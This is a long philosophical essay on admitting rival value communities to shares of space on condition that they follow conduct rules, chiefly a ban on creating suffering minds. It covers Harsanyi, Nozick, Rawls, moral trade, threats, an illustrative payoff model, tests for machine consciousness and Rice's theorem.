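# Admitting rival value systems to the long-term future on condition that they keep certain rules of conduct

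## Shares of the future and the choice between admitting and excluding

Conditional inclusion is a proposal for dividing the resources of space among groups that want to use them very differently. Even a group whose values others find abhorrent would receive a share to use as it likes, provided it never does certain listed things, above all creating minds that suffer. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whom to tolerate and on what terms, but in space more is at stake and a mistake could last longer.

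### Why anyone speaks of shares

Earth catches roughly one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and the Sun is one of at least a hundred billion stars in the Milky Way. Self-copying probes travelling near the speed of light could in principle carry a civilisation to billions of other galaxies. Nobody owns these resources yet. In *How to Make the Future Better*, written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill lists better decisions about space governance among the ways to steer the long-term future. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, quote his fear that the rule will in practice be "seizers keepers", meaning that whichever country or company grabs the resources first holds them indefinitely.

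A share is a portion of the matter, energy and space that a group may use for its own ends. People could get shares by arriving first, by buying them, or by deliberate allocation. In *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, people receive claims on space that they may sell, and the wealthy end up with much of it. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, an essay written in reply, argues that the size of a share affects how long its owner can live. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much negentropy (roughly, the usable energy that any process needs, including thinking) as one. Extra mansions soon stop adding much to a life, but the same is not obviously true of extra years, and the number of years available rises almost in proportion to the resources. The owner of one galaxy would therefore die about a thousand times sooner than the owner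 of a thousand.

The essay's remedy is to ban the sale of shares. A ban also matters for conditional inclusion, because without one, a community that accepted the conditions could sell its share to one that never did. The alternative is to have the conditions pass to each new owner, as a covenant on a house does.

Some people doubt that human property rights would survive the arrival of machines far more capable than humans. If those rights didn't survive, there would be no shares to discuss. The essay acknowledges this doubt and sets it aside, as anyone debating the terms of a division must.

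How much good or harm a share could hold depends on what fills it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider conscious minds that run on computers. Given enough hardware, such minds could probably think at least thousands of times faster than humans, and they would cost far less to keep alive. They could also feel more. Evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure, because an animal can lose every offspring it would ever have had in a few moments in a fire, while no single meal gains it anything comparable. Engineers designing digital minds would not have to keep that balance. Shulman and Bostrom focus mostly on the happy possibilities, though they add that bliss or misery entirely outside human experience might be possible. A single galaxy could hold a great many suffering minds, meaning biological or digital minds whose experiences include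 serious negative ones.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives reasons to think that groups will still disagree about what to do with a galaxy by the time they can reach one. People with different outlooks agree today on the value of health and wealth largely because both help with almost any aim. That agreement will shrink as technology lets people pursue exactly what they value. A life designed to maximise pleasure, for example, would eventually look nothing like one designed to satisfy preferences. The essay compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same spot are still close after ten metres, whichever way each of them goes, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

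A value system is a connected set of aims about what the future should contain, and a value community is a group that holds one and would use a share of the future to pursue it. Most differences between communities, such as one wanting cathedrals and another wilderness, would trouble nobody outside them. But one community might believe that the wicked deserve unending torment and plan to inflict it on simulated sinners. Another might regard digital minds as machinery and not notice if they were in agony. Giving either community a galaxy would seem to make the giver partly responsible for the suffering that resulted.

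Wrongly excluding a value system and wrongly admitting one are both permanent mistakes. Exclusion denies its holders most of what they could have built, and perhaps shuts out a view that was right. If a system is wrongly admitted, its holders can fill their share of the future with suffering, and outsiders may be unable to stop them.

Forethought has warned of both dangers. *Convergence and Compromise* warns that a majority could ban things that it values little but a minority values highly, closing off some of the best futures. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) warns that one malevolent or misguided civilisation could cause suffering many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, a condition called defence dominance, neighbouring civilisations could not stop it. Both outcomes would be cases of lock-in, where some feature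 of the future becomes extremely hard to change.

### Admission on terms

A scheme of conditional inclusion has five parts. The community gets a share of the future. It accepts a list of conduct rules, which prohibit certain kinds of acts for everyone, whatever they believe. Somebody monitors whether the community follows the rules. If it breaks them, it faces sanctions, up to losing its share, because rules without monitoring and sanctions would only be requests. Finally, the scheme includes a procedure for changing the list, since any list people write now will contain mistakes that would otherwise become permanent. The rules are also hard to draft. The space governance supplement to *AI 2040 Plan A* says that settling the exact bounds of torture and slavery may take real reflection by superhuman AI.

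The obvious alternative is value screening, which admits or refuses a community because of what it values, before it has acted. The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known argument for something like it in the 1970s, though he applied it to preferences rather than communities. Harsanyi, a utilitarian, measured the good of society by how far people get what they want. He held that a person's own wants, once corrected for false beliefs and careless reasoning, determine what is good for that person. But he excluded some wants entirely, even corrected ones: sadism, envy, resentment and malice. The sadist remains in the moral community, "but not with his whole personality". Harsanyi argued that utilitarian concern for others rests on goodwill, and that goodwill toward one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt a third out of spite.

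Not every utilitarian agreed. J. J. C. Smart had earlier imagined a universe whose only inhabitant is a sadist, who is happy because he falsely believes that others are in torment. Smart thought this universe better than an empty one, and better than one whose only inhabitant has the same false belief and is saddened by it. He saw nothing wrong with the sadist's pleasure in itself, only with the harm sadists do to victims, and this sadist has no victims.

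Screening values and enforcing conduct rules can lead to opposite decisions about whom to admit. A community that creates minds in agony out of indifference or religious duty may have no malice, so it passes Harsanyi's test even though it breaks the conduct rule. Sadists who are content with fiction fail the test but keep the rule. If the aim is to prevent suffering, the conduct rule gives the right result in both cases.

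Another problem with screening is that motives are hard to observe and easy to fake, especially when a galaxy depends on the result. The range of excluded preferences also tends to grow. Harsanyi's own list includes resentment, which a hostile judge could find in any people with a grievance. Shulman and Bostrom observe that theorists who discount malevolent preferences sometimes go on to discount "unreasonable" ones, such as an obsessive wish to count every blade of grass on the lawns of Princeton. Devoting a galaxy to counting grass would be strange, but it would hurt no one. Harsanyi said that a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate would be a major step forward, but he left developing one for another occasion.

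Screening has the advantage of working before anyone leaves, whereas a conduct rule works only if someone can detect a violation and respond to it. A conduct rule can also have the same effect as screening, because if a community's main aim is the forbidden act, an offer of everything except that act may be worth very little to it.

### Two older floors

Robert Nozick ended *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with what he called a framework for utopia. He argued that people differ too much for any one society to be best for all of them, so the nearest thing to utopia is a setting in which many communities try out their own visions and nobody may impose a vision on anyone else. A community can be as strict as it likes, even abolishing private property or regulating what its members read, provided they joined freely and can leave. A minimal state protects everyone against force, theft and fraud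 and enforces contracts.

Critics reply that this approach relies too heavily on the right to leave. Susan Moller Okin raised this objection in 2002 to theories that let illiberal groups govern themselves as long as members may leave. Girls who grow up with little schooling and marry early often cannot use this right, and the people who need it most tend to be the least able to use it. Nozick recognized part of this problem for children, who must somehow learn what other ways of life exist.

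Consent and exit give digital minds almost no protection. A mind that a community creates on its own computers never chose to join, and its maker may decide whether it can even want to leave. Nozick's state would owe that mind protection from assault if it counted as a person with rights. But that protection would come from an outside power enforcing a list of forbidden acts, which is already most of what conditional inclusion involves.

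John Rawls came closer to the scheme in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), his account of how a just liberal society should deal with other societies. He argued that liberal peoples should accept certain non-liberal peoples, which he called "decent", as equal members of international society. A decent people may favour one religion and reserve high office for its adherents. To qualify, it must not wage aggressive war, its legal system must secure basic human rights and pursue a common good, and its government must consult the groups that make up the society. Rawls's short list of rights includes life and subsistence, freedom from slavery and serfdom, some liberty of conscience, personal property, and similar treatment of similar cases. States that refuse to comply, which he called "outlaw states", may face sanctions and, in grave cases, intervention.

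Cosmopolitan critics, including Kok-Chor Tan, object that this puts tolerance of peoples ahead of the individuals within them. A dissenter in a decent hierarchical society lacks liberties that Rawls would insist on at home, and liberal governments have agreed not to press for them. Rawls could meet the objection by lengthening the list of rights, but each addition would turn some decent peoples into outlaws. Anyone who drafts a list for the settlement of space faces the same trade-off. Rawls's test also covers more than conduct. Decency depends partly on how a society organises itself and on its idea of justice, so a community could abstain from every forbidden act and still fail the test.

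### What people propose now

Goldstein and Salib think that ordinary liberal institutions, markets under democratic government, can manage the far future. They would assign property rights in space in clear, medium-sized bundles, even by letting whoever seizes resources keep them, and let trade move those resources to whoever values them most. An early lead need not bring permanent control, as Rockefeller's head start did not give Standard Oil permanent control of the world's oil. For conflicts of value, they rely on voting, deliberation and minority rights. They picture a hierarchy of federations across space, in which large regions agree to basic constitutional rules for peaceful relations, with weaker requirements in wider federations.

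Markets may not protect minds that suffer. Goldstein and Salib's claim that markets are efficient concerns the preferences of those who buy and sell, which excludes a mind that owns nothing. They concede that frozen values may be more worrying on theories that locate welfare in objective goods such as pleasure. They also want legal rights for AI systems with goals of their own, including protection against abuse, and that protection would be a conduct rule. But a ban on suffering minds must apply at the widest level to hold everywhere, and their federation requires least at that level. *Convergence and Compromise* adds a historical reason for caution. Much moral progress came about because wronged groups protested and organised, and neither chickens nor digital minds designed never to complain could do this.

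Forethought's 2025 essay places its main hope in trade. In a moral trade, people with different moral views make an exchange that each view counts as an improvement. A majority with common-sense values might take the Milky Way while a small group of total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of well-being, takes the other reachable galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. If most people care little about digital minds but could treat them well with little sacrifice, the minority who do care could pay them to do so, and no ban would be needed. This protection lasts only while somebody is willing to pay for it, though, and the essay warns that threats could undo the gains from trade, since a party can also profit by threatening to make things worse.

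The August 2026 essay *A nightwatchman on every probe* argues against letting settlers govern themselves without limit, because even if any one star system is very unlikely to go badly wrong, some will as settlements across billions of galaxies drift apart in culture. It proposes that an AI system arrive at every settlement with the first probe and enforce a small universal code: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, and do not create astronomical suffering. The inhabitants would decide everything else. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the AI system could enforce only that code.

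Because the code binds every settler, nobody has to decide in advance which communities are abhorrent. But it bans only "astronomical" suffering, so it would allow a small torture chamber, which a ban on all suffering minds would not. The authors guess that their enforcer might have to watch every large industrial facility in a star system. The broader ban would need much closer surveillance, since a single suffering mind might run on very little hardware.

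## When a conduct rule beats both admitting and excluding

Enforcing a ban on suffering minds takes resources, the community gives something up by accepting it, and some violations will still occur. Excluding the community may be better if these losses are large, and admitting it without the ban may be better if the danger was small to begin with. The model below, original to this report, shows roughly when each option is best. Its numbers are only illustrative.

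### Three options in numbers

Imagine an assembly that divides up galaxies and is considering one community's claim. Let V be the good that the share would do in the community's hands, leaving grave acts aside. Let p be the chance that the community commits grave acts if nobody interferes, and H the harm that those acts would do. The options are then worth:

- Free admission: V − pH
- Exclusion: 0
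- Conditional inclusion: rV − epH − M

In the last line, r is residual value, the fraction of what the community could achieve by its own standards that it can still achieve under the rule. The escape rate, e, is the fraction of the expected harm that enforcement fails to prevent. M is the loss that enforcement itself causes, including the risk that somebody abuses it.

Suppose that V is 100, p is 0.1 and H is 2,000. Free admission is then worth 100 − 200, or −100. Suppose also that the rule leaves the community nine-tenths of what it wanted (r = 0.9) and that enforcing it uses resources worth 20. Conditional inclusion is then worth 90 − 20 − 200e, or 70 − 200e. If 5 per cent of the expected harm still occurs (e = 0.05), that comes to 60, and the rule beats both alternatives. If half still occurs, it comes to −30, which is much better than free admission but worse than exclusion. The rule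 breaks even with exclusion, which is worth 0, at e = 0.35. Supporters of a scheme therefore have to show that it beats exclusion, not only that monitoring prevents a lot of harm.

The answer also changes with p. Exclusion is worth 0 in every row of this table.

| Chance of grave acts (p) | Free admission | Conditional, e = 0.05 | Conditional, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 80 | 69 | 60 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 65 | 20 |
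| 0.1 | −100 | 60 | −30 |
| 0.5 | −900 | 20 | −430 |
| 0.8 | −1,500 | −10 | −730 |

A community with a 1 per cent chance of committing grave acts is better admitted without the rule, because the rule would prevent at most 20 in expected harm, less than the 30 lost to reduced value (10) and enforcement (20). With an escape rate of 5 per cent, the rule is the best option when the chance of grave acts is between about 1.6 and 70 per cent. With an escape rate of 50 per cent, that range shrinks to between 3 and 7 per cent, and above an escape rate of 70 per cent the rule is never the best option.

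The probability p can also describe the assembly's ignorance, so the assembly doesn't have to bring back value screening to judge how dangerous each community is. If one community in ten will certainly commit grave acts and nobody can tell which, p is 0.1 for each of them. A rule that binds all ten covers this case. The nine harmless communities have to put up with the surveillance, but they may lose little else, since they had no wish to do what the rule forbids.

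If e stays at 0.05 and p at 0.1, conditional inclusion is worth 100r − 30, so it is worse than exclusion when r is below 0.3. At r = 0, the assembly must police the community and bear some remaining risk, even though the community gets nothing it wants. The actual result would probably be worse than −30, because a community whose central aim is the forbidden act is more likely to attempt it and has more reason to hide it. With p at 1 and r at 0, the formula gives −120 even if e stays at 0.05.

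### What the model leaves out

V and r may come from different standards. V is the good that the assembly sees in the share, while r measures loss by the community's own standards. Multiplying them assumes that the assembly regrets the community's losses in proportion, which it might not. For example, a sect forbidden to simulate hell could fill its galaxy with choirs instead, and everyone else would prefer this even though the sect would consider it a poor substitute. Harsanyi gave no weight to sadistic wishes, so he would not count a sadist's frustration as a loss at all. But an assembly that wants each community to succeed on its own terms will take a low r much more seriously.

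Excluding a community is also rarely worth exactly 0, because its share goes to someone else. Admitting it under a rule therefore has to be worth more than the best alternative use of that share. If the next claimant would do good worth 80 with the same galaxy and posed no danger, refusing the first community would be worth 80, and even the well-enforced rule, worth 60, would be the worse choice.

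But people who expect to get nothing may fight. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) describes a hypothetical race between two movements for control of the future. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them, and animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering even if most habitats disappear. Each side has an even chance of winning everything, so if victory is worth 100 and defeat 0, the race is worth 50 to each. But the welfarists could settle for removing 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They could also keep some of every species and add robots and simulations that don't suffer. Each side might then get 60 for certain.

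In bargains like this, how much each side gets depends on its strength. If the ecologists had an 80 per cent chance of winning, a standard bargaining formula would give them about 88 and the welfarists about 34. Tomasik accepts that "might makes right" here, even though it offends ideas of fairness. This is awkward for conditional inclusion, because a powerful community could negotiate a lenient rule and a weak one might get no offer, regardless of how much suffering each was likely to cause.

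The value of H is even harder to agree on, because two people could agree on every fact about the community and its technology and still set H differently. Someone who thinks that digital minds cannot suffer may set H at 0. Free admission is then worth 100, and the rule wastes 30 of that. Someone who gives suffering a hundred times the weight would set H at 200,000. Even a rule with an escape rate of 5 per cent would then be worth −930, and exclusion would be far better.

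If H has no upper limit, any escape rate above 0 makes conditional inclusion unboundedly bad in the model, whatever the other terms are. In *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill take seriously views on which the total amount of good has a ceiling but the total amount of bad has no limit, and one cannot simply cancel against the other. On such a view, a future that steadily devoted a small fraction of its resources to terrible things would probably be worse than nothing, however good the rest of it was.

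Exclusion doesn't remove this risk, because an excluded community might seize resources anyway, and whoever receives its share instead will have some small p of their own. Every option is then unboundedly bad in expectation. The assembly could still ask which option makes the grave acts least likely, and a dangerous community might be safer inside the scheme, where it is watched, than outside it.

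M is probably the easiest term to underestimate. A 1 per cent chance that an enforcement system does 2,000 units of damage uses up the entire 20, leaving nothing for running the system. Forethought's nightwatchman essay lists several ways this could happen. Identical enforcers would share any bug, while varied designs would make it more likely that at least one was flawed. A badly chosen code could become permanent. Even if the system worked perfectly, the surveillance would make the future worse for people who care about privacy or self-determination. If M reached 90, the rule could not beat exclusion even with an escape rate of zero. But if enforcers are going everywhere regardless, most of this loss would occur anyway, and admitting one more community adds little to it.

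### Buying abstention

So far the assembly has made the share conditional on the rule and paid the community nothing for keeping it. Outsiders could instead make a moral trade, in which they let the community have its share unconditionally and then pay it not to commit the act.

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) illustrates such trades with two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty, thinks animals don't matter morally, and eats meat mostly because it is a bit more convenient. They agree that Paul will give up meat if Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering for a modest sum, and Paul directs several hundred dollars a year to a cause he cares about by giving up something he barely valued. Ord also counts it as moral trade when one side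 has no moral motive, as when Victoria pays a stranger to stop eating meat.

Paul accepts little in return for what he gives up because he cares so little about it, and communities indifferent to digital minds might do the same. Tomasik describes groups that want to run learning programs in which some component happens to suffer. These groups have no interest in the suffering itself, and a painless program would do the same work with slightly more resources. Negative utilitarians, who give priority to reducing suffering, could make up the difference by giving these groups stars and planets that they would otherwise have controlled themselves. They could spare them because they aren't trying to fill the universe with anything and need few resources.

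In the model, if the community also values its share at 100, it loses 10 by keeping the rule. With p at 0.1 and an escape rate of 5 per cent, outsiders avoid 190 in expected harm and give up 20 to enforce the rule. Any payment of between 10 and 170 from outsiders to the community would therefore leave both sides better off. They wouldn't need to agree on H. Ord sees no clear way to add up gains that different moral theories measure differently, but a trade only requires each side to compare the deal with what it would have had without one.

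Whether a rule is purchased or imposed also depends on what a party would have had without a deal, which Ord calls the default. A community that already owns its galaxy has a default of 100, so it will refuse an unpaid rule that takes away 10. A community that owns nothing has a default of 0, so it gains 90 from a share with the rule attached. Tomasik compares the purchase to the economist Ronald Coase's treatment of pollution. Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, a factory and its neighbours would reach an efficient arrangement whichever side the law favoured, and the law would only determine who paid whom. Since nobody owns distant galaxies yet, a dispute about whether to pay for abstention is largely a dispute about who is entitled to those galaxies.

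Someone also has to provide the money. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* explains why this is difficult even when many people care. Suppose a million people own a galaxy each, and everyone values copies of themselves a thousand times as much as some good they all share. If each person decides separately, they all make copies. If they all switched to the shared good, each would get a million times as much of it as one person could produce, and so would be a thousand times better off. But each would do better still if the others switched and they didn't.

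Preventing torment is a shared good, because everyone who cares about it benefits no matter who pays. Forethought thinks that even with very advanced technology, voluntary contracts may not get everyone who benefits to pay, since people might alter their own minds to stop caring about torment and so avoid paying. Governments usually deal with this problem through taxes. But a tax also takes money from people who don't care about the cause, so a large programme of paying people to abstain from torment could end up relying on compulsion too.

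Some groups will refuse to trade. People often become less willing to compromise when offered money to give up a sacred value, although they may accept another sacred value in exchange. A community that regards punishing sinners as a duty might therefore take a payment as an insult. Tomasik also considers agents for whom each additional unit of resources is worth more than the last. If a brain's value grows with the square of its size, half the matter in the universe is worth only a quarter as much as all of it, so a 50% chance of getting everything is worth twice as much as a guaranteed half. Such an agent would rather fight than share, though Tomasik thinks agents like this are rare.

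Buyers need to know that the seller is keeping the bargain. Checking this takes much the same monitoring as an imposed rule, so paying for abstention does not avoid M. Ord suggests that the parties could put money into escrow and lose it if they cheat. Buyers also need to know that the seller would otherwise have done the act, which Ord calls counterfactual trust. Victoria's money is wasted if Paul was about to give up meat anyway. Ord thinks contract law can do nothing about this problem, and that counterfactual trust works best over short periods between people who know each other, which rules out most deals between galaxies.

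### Threats

Paul could also have taken up eating meat in order to be paid to stop. Ord recognises that moral trade could encourage this, but doubts that it would make things worse overall, because people who came to believe their offers did more harm than good would stop making them. That is plausible when people make many small deals and learn from them, but less reassuring when the deals concern whole galaxies and there may never be another deal. Even if buyers did learn, one buyer's offer could make threats more attractive to communities that the buyer will never deal with, so most of the harm would fall on others.

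Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a more aggressive version. Bob cares deeply about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice commits herself to mistreating large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Victoria has no such complaint about Paul. Alice and Paul are both offering not to harm animals in return for something, but they differ in what they would have done if nobody had been willing to pay, which is very hard for a buyer to find out.

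In the model, a policy of paying for abstention rewards a community for seeming dangerous. Outsiders gain nothing by paying a community with p at 0.01, because enforcing the rule would cost 20 and prevent only 19 in expected harm. If the community convinces them that p is 1, they could gain by paying anything up to 1,880. Communities that don't care about suffering minds can make this threat most easily, and the people who care most about those minds have the most reason to give in. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

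Threats do more harm when people carry them out. If bads weigh more heavily than goods, spending a small fraction of resources on carrying out threats could destroy most of the value of the future. Better coordination may not help everyone. Forethought points out that when many people pool their efforts behind a shared goal, they also become easier to threaten with something they all dislike. Forethought expects the group to gain overall, but members whose main concern is preventing suffering would bear more of the risk and get less of the benefit.

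If communities get nothing in return for accepting an entry condition, they have much less to gain by looking dangerous. A community that announces that it intends to torture digital minds gets no larger a share than one that says nothing, and it gets no share at all if it pushes the assembly's estimate of p above 70 per cent.

This works only while the assembly controls something the community wants. A group that has already launched its own probes can ignore the conditions and make its threats from outside. Tomasik thinks the easiest time to divide the future among factions is before the first self-copying probes leave, and that may be the only time to impose an entry condition. Even a community that accepted the terms could later demand a payment or a looser rule. It could credibly threaten only the harm that enforcement would fail to stop. With H at 2,000, that harm is 100 if e is 0.05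 and 1,000 if e is 0.5, so a higher escape rate also gives the community more to bargain with.

The rule also covers only the acts on its list, so Alice could threaten something else, such as destroying a nebula that Bob considers sacred. And the assembly's own offer, a share on its terms or nothing, can resemble a threat. If the community could have settled the galaxy without help, an assembly that blocks it leaves it worse off than if the assembly had never existed, which is Bob's complaint about Alice.

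The assembly might respond by including a ban on threats in its terms. Moorhouse and MacAskill say it isn't obvious to them that a legal system which reliably prevented such threats would be mutually agreeable and stable, so they think the problem may arise even where there is law. Agreement might be difficult because communities that expect to gain from threats would want compensation for giving them up, which would reward their ability to threaten. The system could later become unstable if a community grew strong enough to do better by breaking the law than by keeping it. The law would also need a way to tell Alice from Paul, which depends on what each would have done if no buyer had existed. Ord thinks even the person concerned may find this hard to know.

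## Defining the forbidden act

The exact definition of the forbidden act determines how much a conduct rule restricts a community and how much harm it fails to prevent. The rule "Do not create suffering minds" does not define the forbidden act precisely. Few people get through life without grief or severe pain, so almost every parent has created a suffering mind, and a community that followed the rule literally could not have children.

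If the drafters exempted biological minds, a sect could grow its sinners from living tissue instead of programming them. The drafters need a better account of which experiences the rule is meant to prevent.

### Which suffering counts

One way to fix the definition is to judge whole lives, and forbid creating a mind only if its bad experiences would outweigh its good ones. This would allow people to have ordinary children, but it would also allow a maker to torture a mind for a day and then compensate it with centuries of bliss.

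People have long disagreed about whether bliss can compensate for torture. Reducing Suffering's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* describes "necklacing", a method of killing used in 1980s South Africa, in which attackers put a petrol-filled tyre around a victim and set it alight. Death could take 20 minutes. The essay argues that no amount of happiness cancels out such an experience. Some people doubt that pleasure can make up for even much smaller harms. One participant in the discussion of a forum essay, *Against negative utilitarianism*, acts as though pleasure can outweigh a pinprick but isn't sure that this is right. The participant would probably create blissful people if doing so harmed nobody, but is unsure about doing it if it caused a moderate harm. A classical utilitarian, who adds up pleasure and subtracts pain, would think it a terrible waste to refuse a galaxy of bliss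 to avoid a moderate harm.

One possible compromise is to forbid any suffering above a certain intensity and let good experiences make up for the rest. But if the line were at 7 on a scale of 10, a community could keep a mind at 6.9 for a thousand years, while one second at 7.1 would be a crime. Lowering the line would not remove this problem. There is also no such scale, because nobody knows how to compare the intensity of pain in a human with that in a mind of a completely different design.

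Adding a time limit creates more loopholes. If the limit is an hour by the clock, a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human could experience about six weeks of agony in that hour. If the limit is an hour of experienced time, a designer could run a million copies of a suffering mind and stop each after fifty-nine minutes. The drafters could limit the total time across all copies, but philosophers disagree about whether running exactly the same experience twice produces more suffering than running it once.

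The definition must also account for consent. People choose to run ultramarathons and to fast for weeks, and few would want a law against either. Consent carries weight in these cases because the person existed beforehand, had aims of their own and could have said no. None of this holds for a digital mind whose maker chose its wishes. For example, a sect could build minds that see themselves as sinners and beg for punishment. A consent clause would therefore have to cover how the mind came to want the hardship, as well as whether it can stop. The drafters must also decide whether the earlier or the later wish counts when a person agrees to a year-long ordeal with no way out and regrets it within a week.

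### The bans in *AI 2040*

The space governance supplement to *AI 2040 Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, faces these problems in its bans on torture and slavery. It lists questions that would need answers before either ban could be exact. One is what counts as a negatively valenced experience, meaning one that feels bad. Another is whether anything could excuse such an experience, such as its being necessary for a strongly positive life. That exception might cover the grief that comes with love, but also someone who creates beings and claims they need their agony to flourish.

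The supplement leaves the answers to machines much more capable than people. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, superintelligent systems solve whichever philosophical problems are solvable, then work with human governments to plan humanity's future among the stars.

A reader in the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A* asked why the delegates would stop at defining torture. If their machines could do that, the reader argued, they could probably settle most other important moral questions with slightly more time, and the delegates could negotiate the treaty afterwards. A co-author of the scenario largely agreed. The specific rules were there to make the scenario concrete, the co-author explained, but in practice people should mostly be handing such questions over to AI systems by then. The co-author also conceded that AI systems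 might not become good at philosophy by default, and wished the team had thought about this more carefully.

That concession matters a great deal for a rule about suffering. A machine that is bad at philosophy might define suffering in a way that leaves out whole classes of minds, and the mistake would not be as obvious as a bridge collapsing because of bad engineering. The scenario's main safeguard is that many people would work for years alongside systems of roughly human ability before anything more powerful arrived.

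Other readers thought the bans were too narrow. One called them nowhere near sufficient and not particularly well defined. A defender suggested adding a right to leave, and accepted that a rule against brainwashing would be harder to write than one against torture. But a consent clause needs something like such a rule, because otherwise a maker could simply design beings to consent.

Forethought notes that the supplement also discusses markets and votes as ways of deciding which acts are harmful enough to ban. These could settle how much risk people will accept, or whether a hard but consensual life should be legal, but they can't determine whether a particular machine is in pain. The minds most affected would also not yet exist to vote or bid. Forethought would consider delaying the first probes until people had reflected long enough on the rules. It fears that rogue actors would find loopholes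 in a code that was too minimal, and that a code that was too broad could block moral and social progress.

### Tests for consciousness

Even a perfect definition of suffering would be hard to apply without knowing which systems have experiences at all. The most developed test comes from *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in which Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and a large group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists worked out what several scientific theories of consciousness would each require of a machine. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mind contains many specialised modules that work in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a central store of limited capacity that broadcasts it to all of them. The indicators to look for in a machine are therefore the modules, the limited store, the broadcast, and a form of attention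 that lets the system query its modules one after another. Higher-order theories hold that a state is conscious when the mind represents itself as being in it. Their indicators include a mechanism that distinguishes reliable perceptions from noise.

The list has fourteen indicators. None of the systems that the group examined in 2023 was a strong candidate for consciousness, but the group saw no obvious technical barrier to building a system that had the indicators. A revised version of the method, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), treats the indicators as evidence that should raise or lower confidence that a system is conscious. This suits researchers, who can report a probability, but an enforcer has to decide whether to shut a system down, and the method sets no threshold number of indicators for doing so.

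The method also depends on the disputed assumption that running the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, ties consciousness to the physical causal structure of the hardware. Its supporters hold that an ordinary digital computer has almost no consciousness, even while it simulates a human brain in full detail. If computation is enough, a simulated hell on such a computer would be an atrocity, but under integrated information theory it would involve little or no suffering. Inspection could not settle the question, because the two sides could agree about every fact an inspector can observe.

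The indicators concern consciousness, too, and a system could be conscious without ever feeling bad. Thomas Metzinger's *Artificial Suffering* (2021) gives four conditions that a system must meet before it can suffer. It must be conscious, have a model of itself as a subject of experience, and have some states with negative valence. It must also be unable to recognise those states as mere representations, so that it experiences the pain as its own. If Metzinger is right that all four are necessary, a designer could prevent suffering by reliably removing any one of them.

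Metzinger doesn't think people know enough to rely on that yet. He proposes a global moratorium until 2050, which could be ended early or extended, on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. Such a ban needs no scale of intensity or theory of compensation, because it forbids steps that come well before suffering. It would also rule out every happy digital mind. A permanent ban would leave close to zero residual value for a community that wants to fill its galaxy with blissful software. A moratorium on research might also delay the discoveries needed to lift it safely.

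Jonathan Birch, in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), requires less certainty before people take precautions. He calls a system a sentience candidate when the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and when enough is known to identify what might harm the system and design precautions. He argues that precautions for any candidate should be proportionate to the risk, and he would have panels of ordinary citizens judge what is proportionate. He wants AI regulation to stay ahead of current technology by accounting for how it could credibly develop.

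This gives an enforcer something to act on, but proportion is harder to judge at the scale of a galaxy. If a design has a 1 per cent chance of suffering and a community plans to run a trillion copies, the expected number of sufferers is ten billion, although there may well be none. A panel from a community that depends on the design will judge proportion differently from a panel of outsiders. Birch also warns against trusting a machine's reports about its feelings. A language model has learned from human writing how people describe pain, so it can produce such descriptions whether or not it feels any. A community under inspection could also train its minds to report contentment.

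In *Digital Suffering* (2022), Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley propose a more direct method called Access, Monitor, Prevent. It relies on a thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers, in which a person has a switch between part of their brain and a silicon circuit that does exactly the same job. If the silicon produced a different experience, say blue where the neurons produced red, flipping the switch back and forth would make the person's experience alternate between the two colours. But the person wouldn't notice or mention the change, because everything their brain does would stay the same. Chalmers finds this very implausible and concludes that systems that work in the same way have the same experiences. An operator who knows which working states accompany pain in one system can then watch for them in another and intervene.

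The argument is most useful for emulations, which are software copies of human brains, since people already know a good deal about when humans are in pain. It helps much less with a mind that works unlike any on Earth. A rule based on it might have to confine everyone to minds resembling those we understand.

### What no checking program can do

Even if everyone agreed on which computations suffer, no checking program could correctly determine, for every other program and before anyone runs it, whether that program would ever create a suffering mind.

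No checker can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will create suffering. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program could test the even numbers one by one and start a simulated hell if it ever found an exception. It would create suffering only if the conjecture were false, so a perfect checker could settle the conjecture just by reading the program. The search could be replaced with any other calculation, with the hell starting if that calculation finished. A perfect checker could therefore determine whether any program ever stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this.

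Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in the early 1950s. Rice's theorem states that no general procedure can decide a question about what programs compute if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. The theorem covers only the relation between a program's inputs and its outputs, and two programs with the same outputs might differ in whether anything inside them suffers. The Goldbach argument still applies, because it needs only one program that causes suffering when it runs and a harmless calculation to run before it.

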